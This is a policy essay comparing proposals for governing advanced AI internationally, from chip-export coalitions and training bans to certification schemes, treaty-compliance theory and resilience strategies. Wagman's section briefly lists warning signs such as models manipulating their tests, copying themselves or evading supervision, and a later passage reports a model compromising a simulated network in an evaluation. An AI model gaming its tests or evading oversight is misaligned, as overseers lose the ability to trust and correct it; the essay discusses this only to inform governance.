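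The research ban is the most unusual part. Members would prohibit or closely supervise work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training across scattered small clusters, or improves AI chips. They also could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and penalise offenders, and American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede a few people with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, would be much harder to notice.

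Coalition members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, although the coalition could end that too. The coalition would spy on suspicious projects and, as a last resort, could use force against them. Scher and colleagues hope that these pressures, along with offers of security and access to AI for permitted uses, would bring in nearly every state. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

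This plan still depends on national governments more than its two-member council suggests. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, the coalition would rely on local authorities to check sales records and search buildings, which weak states do badly. At the speed assumed above, a group of 100 H100s that the police missed would reach the banned level in about four months. A strong state could also be a problem, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires both the United States and China to agree, even if the site belongs to one of them. Scher and colleagues expect each country's spies to make up for this veto.

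The plan has also become outdated quickly. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. By September 2026, the head of the AI company Anthropic was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, once models can do AI research, governments must control how people run them as well as how they train them, and that takes more intrusive monitoring.

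### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei also wants a coalition, but one made up of democracies. He proposed this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the democracies would share supply chains, keep adversaries out of them and tighten controls on chip exports. China, which would help run the system under the draft agreement, would be the main target of Amodei's controls.

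His September essay adds a plan for slowing down, which he calls pacing. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees to check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way. The democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says these steps need not happen strictly in order. Training would continue throughout, whereas Scher and colleagues want large training runs to stop.

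The two plans also differ over America's lead. Scher and colleagues list losing it among the drawbacks of their agreement, and accept that. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", NDTV reported. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that Beijing cannot overtake during a slowdown. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power because companies in democratic countries built the tools, and that their main task is to avoid wasting this lead. Such controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

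The lead may be too short for the slowdown Amodei wants, which he hopes could give safety researchers an extra year or two. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the democracies slowed down alone, they would use up that lead well before the end of the first year. They would need China to slow down as well, or chip controls that held China back much more than present ones have.

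China has little reason to agree to the first. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. This approach uses the choke points as bargaining leverage, but they lose much of that leverage if Chinese leaders believe the controls will stay whatever China does.

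Finke considers a mixed membership, with the NATO countries and China inside the agreement and some weaker AI developers outside. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond in time. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and the surrender of all large chip clusters, which makes leaving harder but also keeps members bound for longer if the controls on outsiders fail.

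### When weak institutions protect

A choke point works only as long as buyers cannot make the item themselves. In his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans gave a reason to expect that many governments will remain unable to do so. Building a bomb takes years of work by large teams of specialists, who must be able to report failures honestly and correct one another's mistakes. Where laws and professional standards restrain political leaders, managers leave much of the work to the scientists. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty tend to interfere. They set impossible deadlines, promote favourites and punish people who bring bad news, so the scientists hide problems or leave. The project then stalls, even if the ruler badly wants a bomb and can pay for it.

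Iraq under Saddam Hussein fits this account. It had oil money and foreign-trained physicists, but the regime imprisoned two of the most important, Jafar Dhia Jafar and Hussain al-Shahristani. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, though it is an imperfect test because nobody can know what a few more years would have produced. Libya is a better test. It bought centrifuge equipment from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but much of the equipment was still in crates when Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

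Hymans's argument concerns how leaders treat experts, so it does not apply to all autocracies. China tested a bomb in 1964, after senior officials had protected many of its weapons scientists from the political campaigns of the time. Interference does not always prevent success, either. North Korea built nuclear weapons under one of the most personal dictatorships, after decades of effort. Pakistan, where the army and civilian politicians have repeatedly fought over power, built them with the help of centrifuge designs Khan took from the Netherlands. Weak institutions make failure more likely and success slower, which gives other countries more time to act.

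The protection that weak institutions provide should be strongest where a country needs a large organisation to work well for years and cannot buy the necessary experience. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and lithography machines and advanced chip factories are probably even harder to build. Training a leading AI model from scratch also takes skilled teams and a lot of equipment, though the teams are much smaller than those needed to build a chip industry. Weak institutions offer no such protection against a copied AI model, which a handful of people can run, or against a pathogen like the one Bostrom imagined.

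A weak state's lack of skills also doesn't help when outsiders bring the skills with them. A foreign company could put its own engineers in a data centre there, and the host government would only have to leave them alone. A government can also be capable of building a weapon but bad at controlling the people who know how. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea as well as Libya.

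### Outsiders and competing sellers

Countries outside these clubs have good reason to resent them. Under the draft agreement, most of the world would accept limits on its chips and research, and two governments could change the rules without its consent. Amodei's coalition would leave out some of the countries it is most meant to restrain. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that AI governance cannot stop with such a group and proposes a process through the United Nations. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

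A club can ignore such complaints while buyers have no other seller. Most countries never had a say in the nuclear suppliers' lists, but they still need suppliers if they want reactors. Once another seller appears, buyers who think the rules are unfair can go to that seller instead. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, expects developing countries that depend on Chinese goods and investment to refuse to join rival blocs, especially if Washington offers them no alternative. He favours limiting trade in technologies that threaten American security and continuing to trade in most other things.

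Excluded countries may also have choke points of their own. China produces most of the world's refined rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components. NDTV reported that Washington had to avoid provoking new limits on rare earths while trying to hold back China's AI. Controls can also speed up the search for substitutes. When the Trump administration was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing avoided buying them so that its own chip industry could grow.

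The members' wish to sell is at least as serious a threat. In 2008, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule requiring inspections of all nuclear activities, although India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 1974 test had led to the group's creation. France and Russia soon signed nuclear agreements with India too. China joined the group in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. Other members disputed its claim that an older contract covered them. Because the group decides by consensus, it could not censure a member that objected. These exceptions weakened the rules, but the group still exists and its members still refuse many sales of sensitive equipment.

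Democracies are as prone to this as other suppliers. McFaul recalls that American leaders could not stop Western Europe from buying Soviet gas during the Cold War. AI companies in the same country also compete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages other companies to race.

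Selling a dangerous technology can help contain it if buyers accept conditions in return, as the nuclear suppliers' customers do. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants the United States to export its computing power to everyone except China. But conditions are harder to impose on buyers who can turn to another supplier. When Huawei, Nvidia's largest Chinese competitor, bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, officials in Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer.

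## The view that weaker states can be helped or pressed to a common standard

Egypt could weigh an American offer against a Chinese one because both countries wanted its business. Some people see an opportunity here, since a government that wants chips, training or customers may accept limits to get them. They would bring weaker states up to a common standard by helping them, by making trade depend on the rules those states adopt, or both.

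The case for helping weaker states rests partly on self-interest. Brookings' *Sovereignty's Last Best Chance*, a 2008 book chapter, argues that even powerful countries cannot protect their citizens alone, because terrorism, disease and nuclear smuggling cross borders. On this view, a state must answer for what it does to people abroad, and powerful states have a "responsibility to build" the capacity of weaker ones.

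Countries can meet a common standard through different mechanisms that achieve the same outcome, which researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) call "functional equivalence". One country might stop unlicensed AI training through a regulator and the courts, and another through a state-owned electricity company. This would suit states with very different institutions, but someone would still have to judge whether the two systems worked equally well.

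### Breaches without bad intentions

Whether help can work depends on why states break rules. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom violate a treaty on purpose. They admitted that nobody could prove either that states generally keep their promises or that they keep only the ones that suit them. As an example, they asked how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assumed that states are generally willing to comply because they found this assumption more useful for improving treaties. They also thought it plausible, since governments negotiate treaties to fit their interests and officials tend to follow existing rules rather than weigh the pros and cons each time.

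They traced most apparent breaches to three causes, the first of which is unclear language. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so American lawyers invented an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers nominally volunteered to sell less in the United States. Whether this broke the rules was open to argument. A limit on AI training could be similarly unclear. If the limit were 10²⁴ calculations, a company might train a model in three stages of 4 × 10²³ and insist that each was a separate run.

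States also fail to meet their commitments because they lack the means. Even a poor government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide must change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, scientists, officials and money. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases, only about half its members had fully reported how much of the gases they used, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries, and experts appointed by the members found that these countries lacked the knowledge to collect the data. Rich countries fall short too. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control exports were presumably strongest.

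The third cause is time, because economies change slowly and a treaty's record can look worse in its early years than it will later. Negotiators often begin with light duties that poorer states can manage, and add to them later. The ozone agreements started in 1985 with a promise to cooperate on research and policy. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same year.

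Chayes and Chayes did not expect perfect compliance. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit on interstate highways, and the police tolerate it. Even arms treaties have survived serious breaches. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory. The Americans protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The breach left the main bargain intact, because neither side deployed the nationwide defences that the treaty prohibited. Such tolerance would be harder to justify for a technology where one breach could do irreversible damage.

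Their remedies, which follow from the three causes, were clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, and technical and financial help. They also favoured openness, because a state has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to find out. They were wary of sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise, and mostly a way for major powers to punish weaker countries.

### What countries want in return

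Money for inspectors does not help if a government thinks the rules are unfair. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offers countries something in exchange for restraint. It recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed members. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

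India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its leaders called the treaty discriminatory because countries without nuclear weapons had to renounce them at once, while the five recognized nuclear powers promised only disarmament talks with no deadline. India also had a military reason to keep the option of building a bomb, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb two years later. Even a fairer treaty might therefore not have won India over.

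Most countries accepted the exchange. More than 130 had joined by the early 1990s, and Chayes and Chayes judged that their compliance was high. But many had other reasons to comply. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece hostile to AI treaties, credits American power, arguing that most allies stopped short of building a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them. Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to give up plans for plants that could extract plutonium. Because some countries were offered technology and protection while also being threatened, it is hard to tell how much the bargain itself achieved.

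Indonesia's dispute over flu samples is better evidence that fairness matters, because the country held something that others needed. The WHO runs a network in which countries send flu viruses to a few laboratories, and companies use the results to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sharing samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that poor countries supplied the viruses but could not afford the vaccines. The refusal made it harder for scientists to track a virus that might have caused a pandemic. In 2011 WHO members agreed that manufacturers using the network's samples would provide vaccines or other benefits in return.

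Indonesia withheld its virus samples to bargain for better terms. It had the means to share them, as it had done before, and it gained no military advantage from withholding them. A government could do the same with AI by refusing to report incidents or let inspectors visit its data centres until it received something in return. But few countries have anything in AI as hard to replace as samples of a dangerous virus circulating within their borders.

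### Who writes the rules for AI

Many governments have had little say in AI agreements. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, described this pattern in the Argentine newspaper Perfil. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 member countries and is supposedly open to others. But to join, a country must endorse principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote in 2019, even if it had no part in them. UNESCO's recommendation was far more inclusive. All 194 member states, including China, adopted it in 2021, but they have applied it unevenly, especially its commitments on transparency, accountability and the rule of law.

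The United States may also set rules for others without their agreement. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects the rest of the world to sign up to an American system if Washington acts alone. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects that American AI governance is taking shape through executive power and companies' plans, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

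China has offered these countries an alternative. In 2026 it announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, a group of 38 countries meant to help developing countries build and use AI. Its work includes investing in infrastructure and transferring technology. Ramos points out that all its founding members also take part in China's Belt and Road programme of overseas construction and investment, and she thinks China wants to write the AI rules for everyone else. Citing Reuters, she writes that the State Department responded by preparing a letter that urges partners in American initiatives to take sides.

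Some kinds of help are safer than others. Training a regulator's staff makes a country better at containment, but giving it large numbers of advanced chips adds another place that inspectors must watch. The help offered under the nuclear treaty has the same weakness, because reactors and skills meant for electricity can also bring a country closer to a bomb. Access to AI through a monitored cloud service is a safer reward because the supplier can withdraw it if the customer breaks the rules, but this also makes it less attractive to governments that worry about dependence.

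In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah asks for money and training for African regulators, independent evaluators with real access to AI systems, and a formal voice for countries that host no leading laboratory. Most African countries use advanced AI models but do not build them, and he expects them to suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and job losses from AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed measures including a scientific panel, a network to train officials, a global fund and a small AI office, none of which would compel a government or a company to do anything.

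### Making trade depend on the rules

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a stronger incentive in Foreign Affairs. He doubts that the United States and China will soon agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He wants governments to set up an international body that writes safety standards, checks whether countries have adopted them, and publishes which countries pass and fail. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that passed. He and colleagues had already proposed certifying jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, in 2023.

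A group of governments would begin with a declaration, so they would not have to wait for parliaments to ratify a treaty. The members would agree on standards and write them into national law. These might ban models that create serious biological dangers, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would then review each country's laws and regulations. It could also collect data from companies that supply computing power, and leading developers could agree to share information directly.

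The members would impose the penalties. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell such a country chips, cloud services or the most capable models. The Netherlands might withhold lithography machines, Germany advanced optics and South Korea memory chips. Trager also wants rewards for countries that comply.

The proposal uses the same choke points as the coalitions led by great powers or democracies. The main difference is that any country could qualify, whatever its alliances or system of government. Trager models it on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. Banks then treat those countries as risky customers. A paragraph in a G7 summit declaration created the task force in 1989, with 16 members. It now has 40, and about 200 countries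 and territories have promised to follow its standards.

The body Trager proposes would not send international inspectors into companies, so it would avoid one of the main obstacles to an AI treaty. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, according to Chatham House, a British research institute. Trager expects both China and the United States to join, particularly if their trading partners do. He thinks the body could be running within months but concedes it might leave gaps.

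Without inspectors, a state can also more easily comply only on paper. Anyone can read a law that requires companies to report AI accidents, but finding out whether they do is much harder. The computing data would reveal some breaches if the companies supplying it were honest and the work took place in data centres they ran.

A certificate could also be unfair to countries with little AI. Suppose Ghana had no rules on self-improving AI because nobody there was building it. If members refused to sell Ghana AI models for that reason, they would harm its hospitals and businesses without making anyone much safer. The body could avoid this by imposing requirements only on countries with more than a certain amount of computing power. Before judging governments, it could also help them draft laws and train staff.

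### A pact about when to stop

Shlomit Wagman also draws on the financial task force, where she chaired the risk group and spent years designing and evaluating standards. Wagman (2026) argues that it changed behaviour on a large scale because it shared duties between governments and private companies and made evasion costly for both.

She applied this experience to relations between the great powers in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). She argues that neither country will slow down unless it is confident that the other faces similar limits. The two share an interest in keeping control of AI that can copy itself, evade supervision or help people create a biological catastrophe, and Wagman does not think they also need to agree on privacy, censorship or the use of AI in war.

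The two governments would therefore agree in advance on warning signs. These could include AI doing rapidly more AI research on its own, models trying to manipulate their tests in more sophisticated ways, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work before those abilities appeared. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

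Her pact would require less change at first than a ban on large training runs, because both countries could continue until a warning sign appeared. The hardest decision would come then. A government with a promising new system might dispute the test results or argue that its safeguards were adequate. Clear thresholds would make such disputes harder, though companies might learn to stay just below them.

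### Whether middle powers can apply pressure

According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want pressure to come from outside the United States and China. They propose that the European Union and countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa act as a group. To sell in the group's combined markets, AI companies would have to test their models before release and submit to independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, monitor incidents together and agree on limits for the most advanced AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

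Such a group has some political support. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in a joint call for measures to control the most advanced models. The signatories included democracies such as Canada and Australia, but also Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Countries with different kinds of government can therefore want similar controls, although signing a statement is much easier than closing a market.

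LaForge and Orr's plan depends on whether companies need these customers more than the customers need the companies. A company would lose revenue if the group turned it away, but the countries would lose AI services that their factories, hospitals and armed forces might rely on. The Economist warned that the United States might use this dependence as leverage, as it has used its allies' need for military protection. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, who said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", partly because the country lacked the right chips. The adviser thought this made a coalition more necessary.

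The threat to close a market would be more believable if the countries had alternatives. The Economist recommends that they build their own data centres and keep the ability to switch to models that anyone can run. But these models are the hardest to contain, so a country could gain bargaining power over American companies while making containment harder. A group that bought most of its AI from two countries would also find it hard to punish either of them for long.

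### Why good compliance may mean easy promises

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom challenged the optimism of Chayes and Chayes. They accepted that states generally keep their treaties and that penalties are rare, but argued that both are true because most treaties require little.

They compared treaties to school concerts. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district, which now rehearse only a quarter as often, make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that has not cut its support for music. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they avoided promises they would be tempted to break.

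Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their view, Cold War arms agreements were mostly shallow. The first major agreement on long-range nuclear weapons froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the next let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cut in CFCs came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, so that treaty may have been shallower than the size of the cut suggests.

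Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. To take a simple case, suppose a treaty is worth one unit a year to each member, and a country that cheats makes a single gain before the others notice. They respond by suspending the treaty's benefits for some years. If governments value each year 5 per cent less than the one before, the suspension must last this long to make cheating unprofitable:

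| Gain from cheating, in years of treaty benefit | Years of suspension needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 31 |
| 18 | 58 |
| 19 or more | no length is enough |

Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Two periods of punishment were enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment could support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

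This reasoning helps to explain the appeal of using trade to enforce AI rules. Suppose that a cheat also lost access to chips and cloud services worth two units a year, for a total yearly loss of three. Deterring a gain of 15 would then take six years of punishment instead of 31. But if the cheat had only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, deterrence would take 15 years. And if a government thought advanced AI would give it a lasting military advantage, it might consider the gain larger than any loss of trade.

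The same rule can also require little change from one country and a lot from another. A ban on enormous training runs would require Ghana to give up almost nothing today, so help with inspectors might be all it needed to comply. The United States and China have the means to comply, but they would have to give up work they value highly, and they are the countries that others would find hardest to penalize.

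### What would settle the dispute

Both sides have cited oil pollution from tankers. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance, then pump it out along with leftover oil. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could release, but hardly anyone could check what captains did at sea, and stricter limits achieved little. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate tanks for seawater, which kept it from mixing with the oil. Compliance was close to 100 per cent, although the tanks were expensive.

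Chayes and Chayes saw this as officials solving a problem by choosing a rule that port authorities could easily check. Downs and colleagues pointed out that a port could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Because the new rules made breaches both easier to see and costlier to commit, the case is not evidence for one explanation over the other. One lesson for AI is that a rule requiring equipment that physically prevents the harm is easier to enforce than a limit on what people do out of sight. The laws that Trager's body would read are as easy to check as a tank, but they don't prevent harm unless someone applies them.

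Chayes and Chayes would be right if breaches came mainly from states that lacked staff, money or clear instructions, and if those states complied once they got help, without any threat. They would also need examples of demanding treaties that lasted without serious penalties. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War may be examples, since one of them cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues conceded that such treaties exist, but doubted that these agreements demanded as much as they seemed to, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

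Downs and colleagues would be right if capable states broke demanding rules when they gained from it, and if compliance fell as treaties demanded more without stronger penalties. They had good evidence for the first condition. The United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, breaching trade rules that both were able to follow. Rich countries were also often among the main violators of fishing agreements, because they saw little reason to restrain their own fleets if others would not do the same.

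They also observed that when governments deepened world trade rules in the 1990s, they strengthened the penalties for breaking them. Under the old system, a country accused of a breach could block retaliation, and members had authorised retaliation only once. Under the new system, authorisation became almost automatic. So negotiators thought deeper rules needed stronger penalties, though they could have been wrong.

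Governments tend to add penalties to treaties where they expect cheating, so a strict treaty could have more breaches than a lax one even if its penalties worked. Changes unrelated to a country's behaviour would therefore give better evidence than a simple comparison of treaties with and without penalties. If a donor closed a training programme because of its own budget problems, researchers could see whether compliance fell in the countries that lost it. If one port began to detain ships while similar ports did not, researchers could compare the ships that used each.

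The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Chayes and Chayes described how the United States persuaded Japan to accept a temporary halt to whaling by threatening trade sanctions. They also thought some governments had signed human rights treaties without intending to keep them. Downs and colleagues wrote that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than either penalties or better ways of settling disputes.

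Chayes and Chayes still disagreed with Downs and colleagues about which states to admit. They were willing to start with easy duties so that nearly every state could join, and to make those duties stricter later. Downs and colleagues suggested that a smaller group, limited to states that would rarely need to break the rules, might achieve more, but they did not know whether governments had to choose between a strong agreement and a large membership. With AI, a small group could start with strict rules but would leave out countries that might later matter. A large group would need time to tighten its rules. Even the ozone agreements, with cheap substitutes available, took five years to move from a general promise to an agreed phase-out.

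## The view that societies should prepare for the technology to spread

AI abilities can spread much faster than governments tightened the ozone agreements. One American company had shared its AI's ability to attack software only with selected partners, but in 2026 the same ability appeared within five months in a Chinese model that anyone could download. Some researchers doubt that governments can coordinate controls that quickly, and want to put most of the effort into limiting the harm a technology does once it has spread.

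Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They urge governments to reject non-proliferation policies, which limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls on chips, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

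### The case against non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce such limits for long. Many organisations have already published the code, data and methods needed to build capable models, and even the most expensive training run costs little compared with a national budget. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have more data centres to watch, while criminals could ignore the licensing rules. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises a similar problem for weapons of mass destruction, which is that outsiders cannot detect misuse of a capable model or verify its purpose once it runs on somebody's own computer.

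*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they were partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to make, and governments didn't have to rebuild the controls every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, and think chip controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

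A country that relies on non-proliferation could also be badly exposed when that policy fails. If only three companies have a dangerous model, hospitals and power companies may not prepare for attacks that use it, and one theft or cheaper training method could then put them all at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if most software depended on the same few models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in all the software that used that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

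Supporters of this view also object to restricting people who have done no harm. The US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed that all such software include a backdoor for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

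Their alternative is resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had called for more attention to adaptation as a complement to limits on AI itself. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against the first harm, and remedying the damage that follows. If fraudsters use AI to write scam emails, for instance, police could pursue them, email providers could filter the messages, and banks could refund the victims.

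Narayanan and Kapoor think many such measures would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They are more cautious about promoting open models and making powerful AI widely available to defenders, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still take these steps for now, with governments ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a change of course would affect only later models.

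Supporters of this view have a useful precedent in cybersecurity. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks, have for years been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became a core defensive tool, partly because a company has deeper access to its own software than outsiders do. The early internet was less reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

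Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation based on these ideas. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence. They also accept that slowing change can give societies valuable time.

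### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains how such time might be used. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed ability. The frontier is whatever the best models can do at a given time. Building those models takes enormous data centres, so chip controls can limit who builds them. A fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, may also need a world-class data centre at first, but often a high-end gaming chip is enough only a couple of years later.

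Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI abilities from terrorists would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

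Dangerous abilities appear in the best models before they become widely available, and Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help power companies rebuild their security, for example, or stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because preparation can start sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

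On this view, containment is a way to gain time, which some countries need more than others. Suppose a capability will spread in five months, and one country needs four months to secure its hospitals while another needs twelve. The first will be ready, but the second will be exposed for seven months. Three more months of delay would not help the first country but would cut the second's exposure to four months. Delay can therefore help slow countries most, provided they are preparing.

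### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it was the first model to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the network had no active defenders.

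Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of major companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed $100 million in free credits, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Mythos #2*. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quoted a co-founder of the security company Semgrep as saying that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing exploits.

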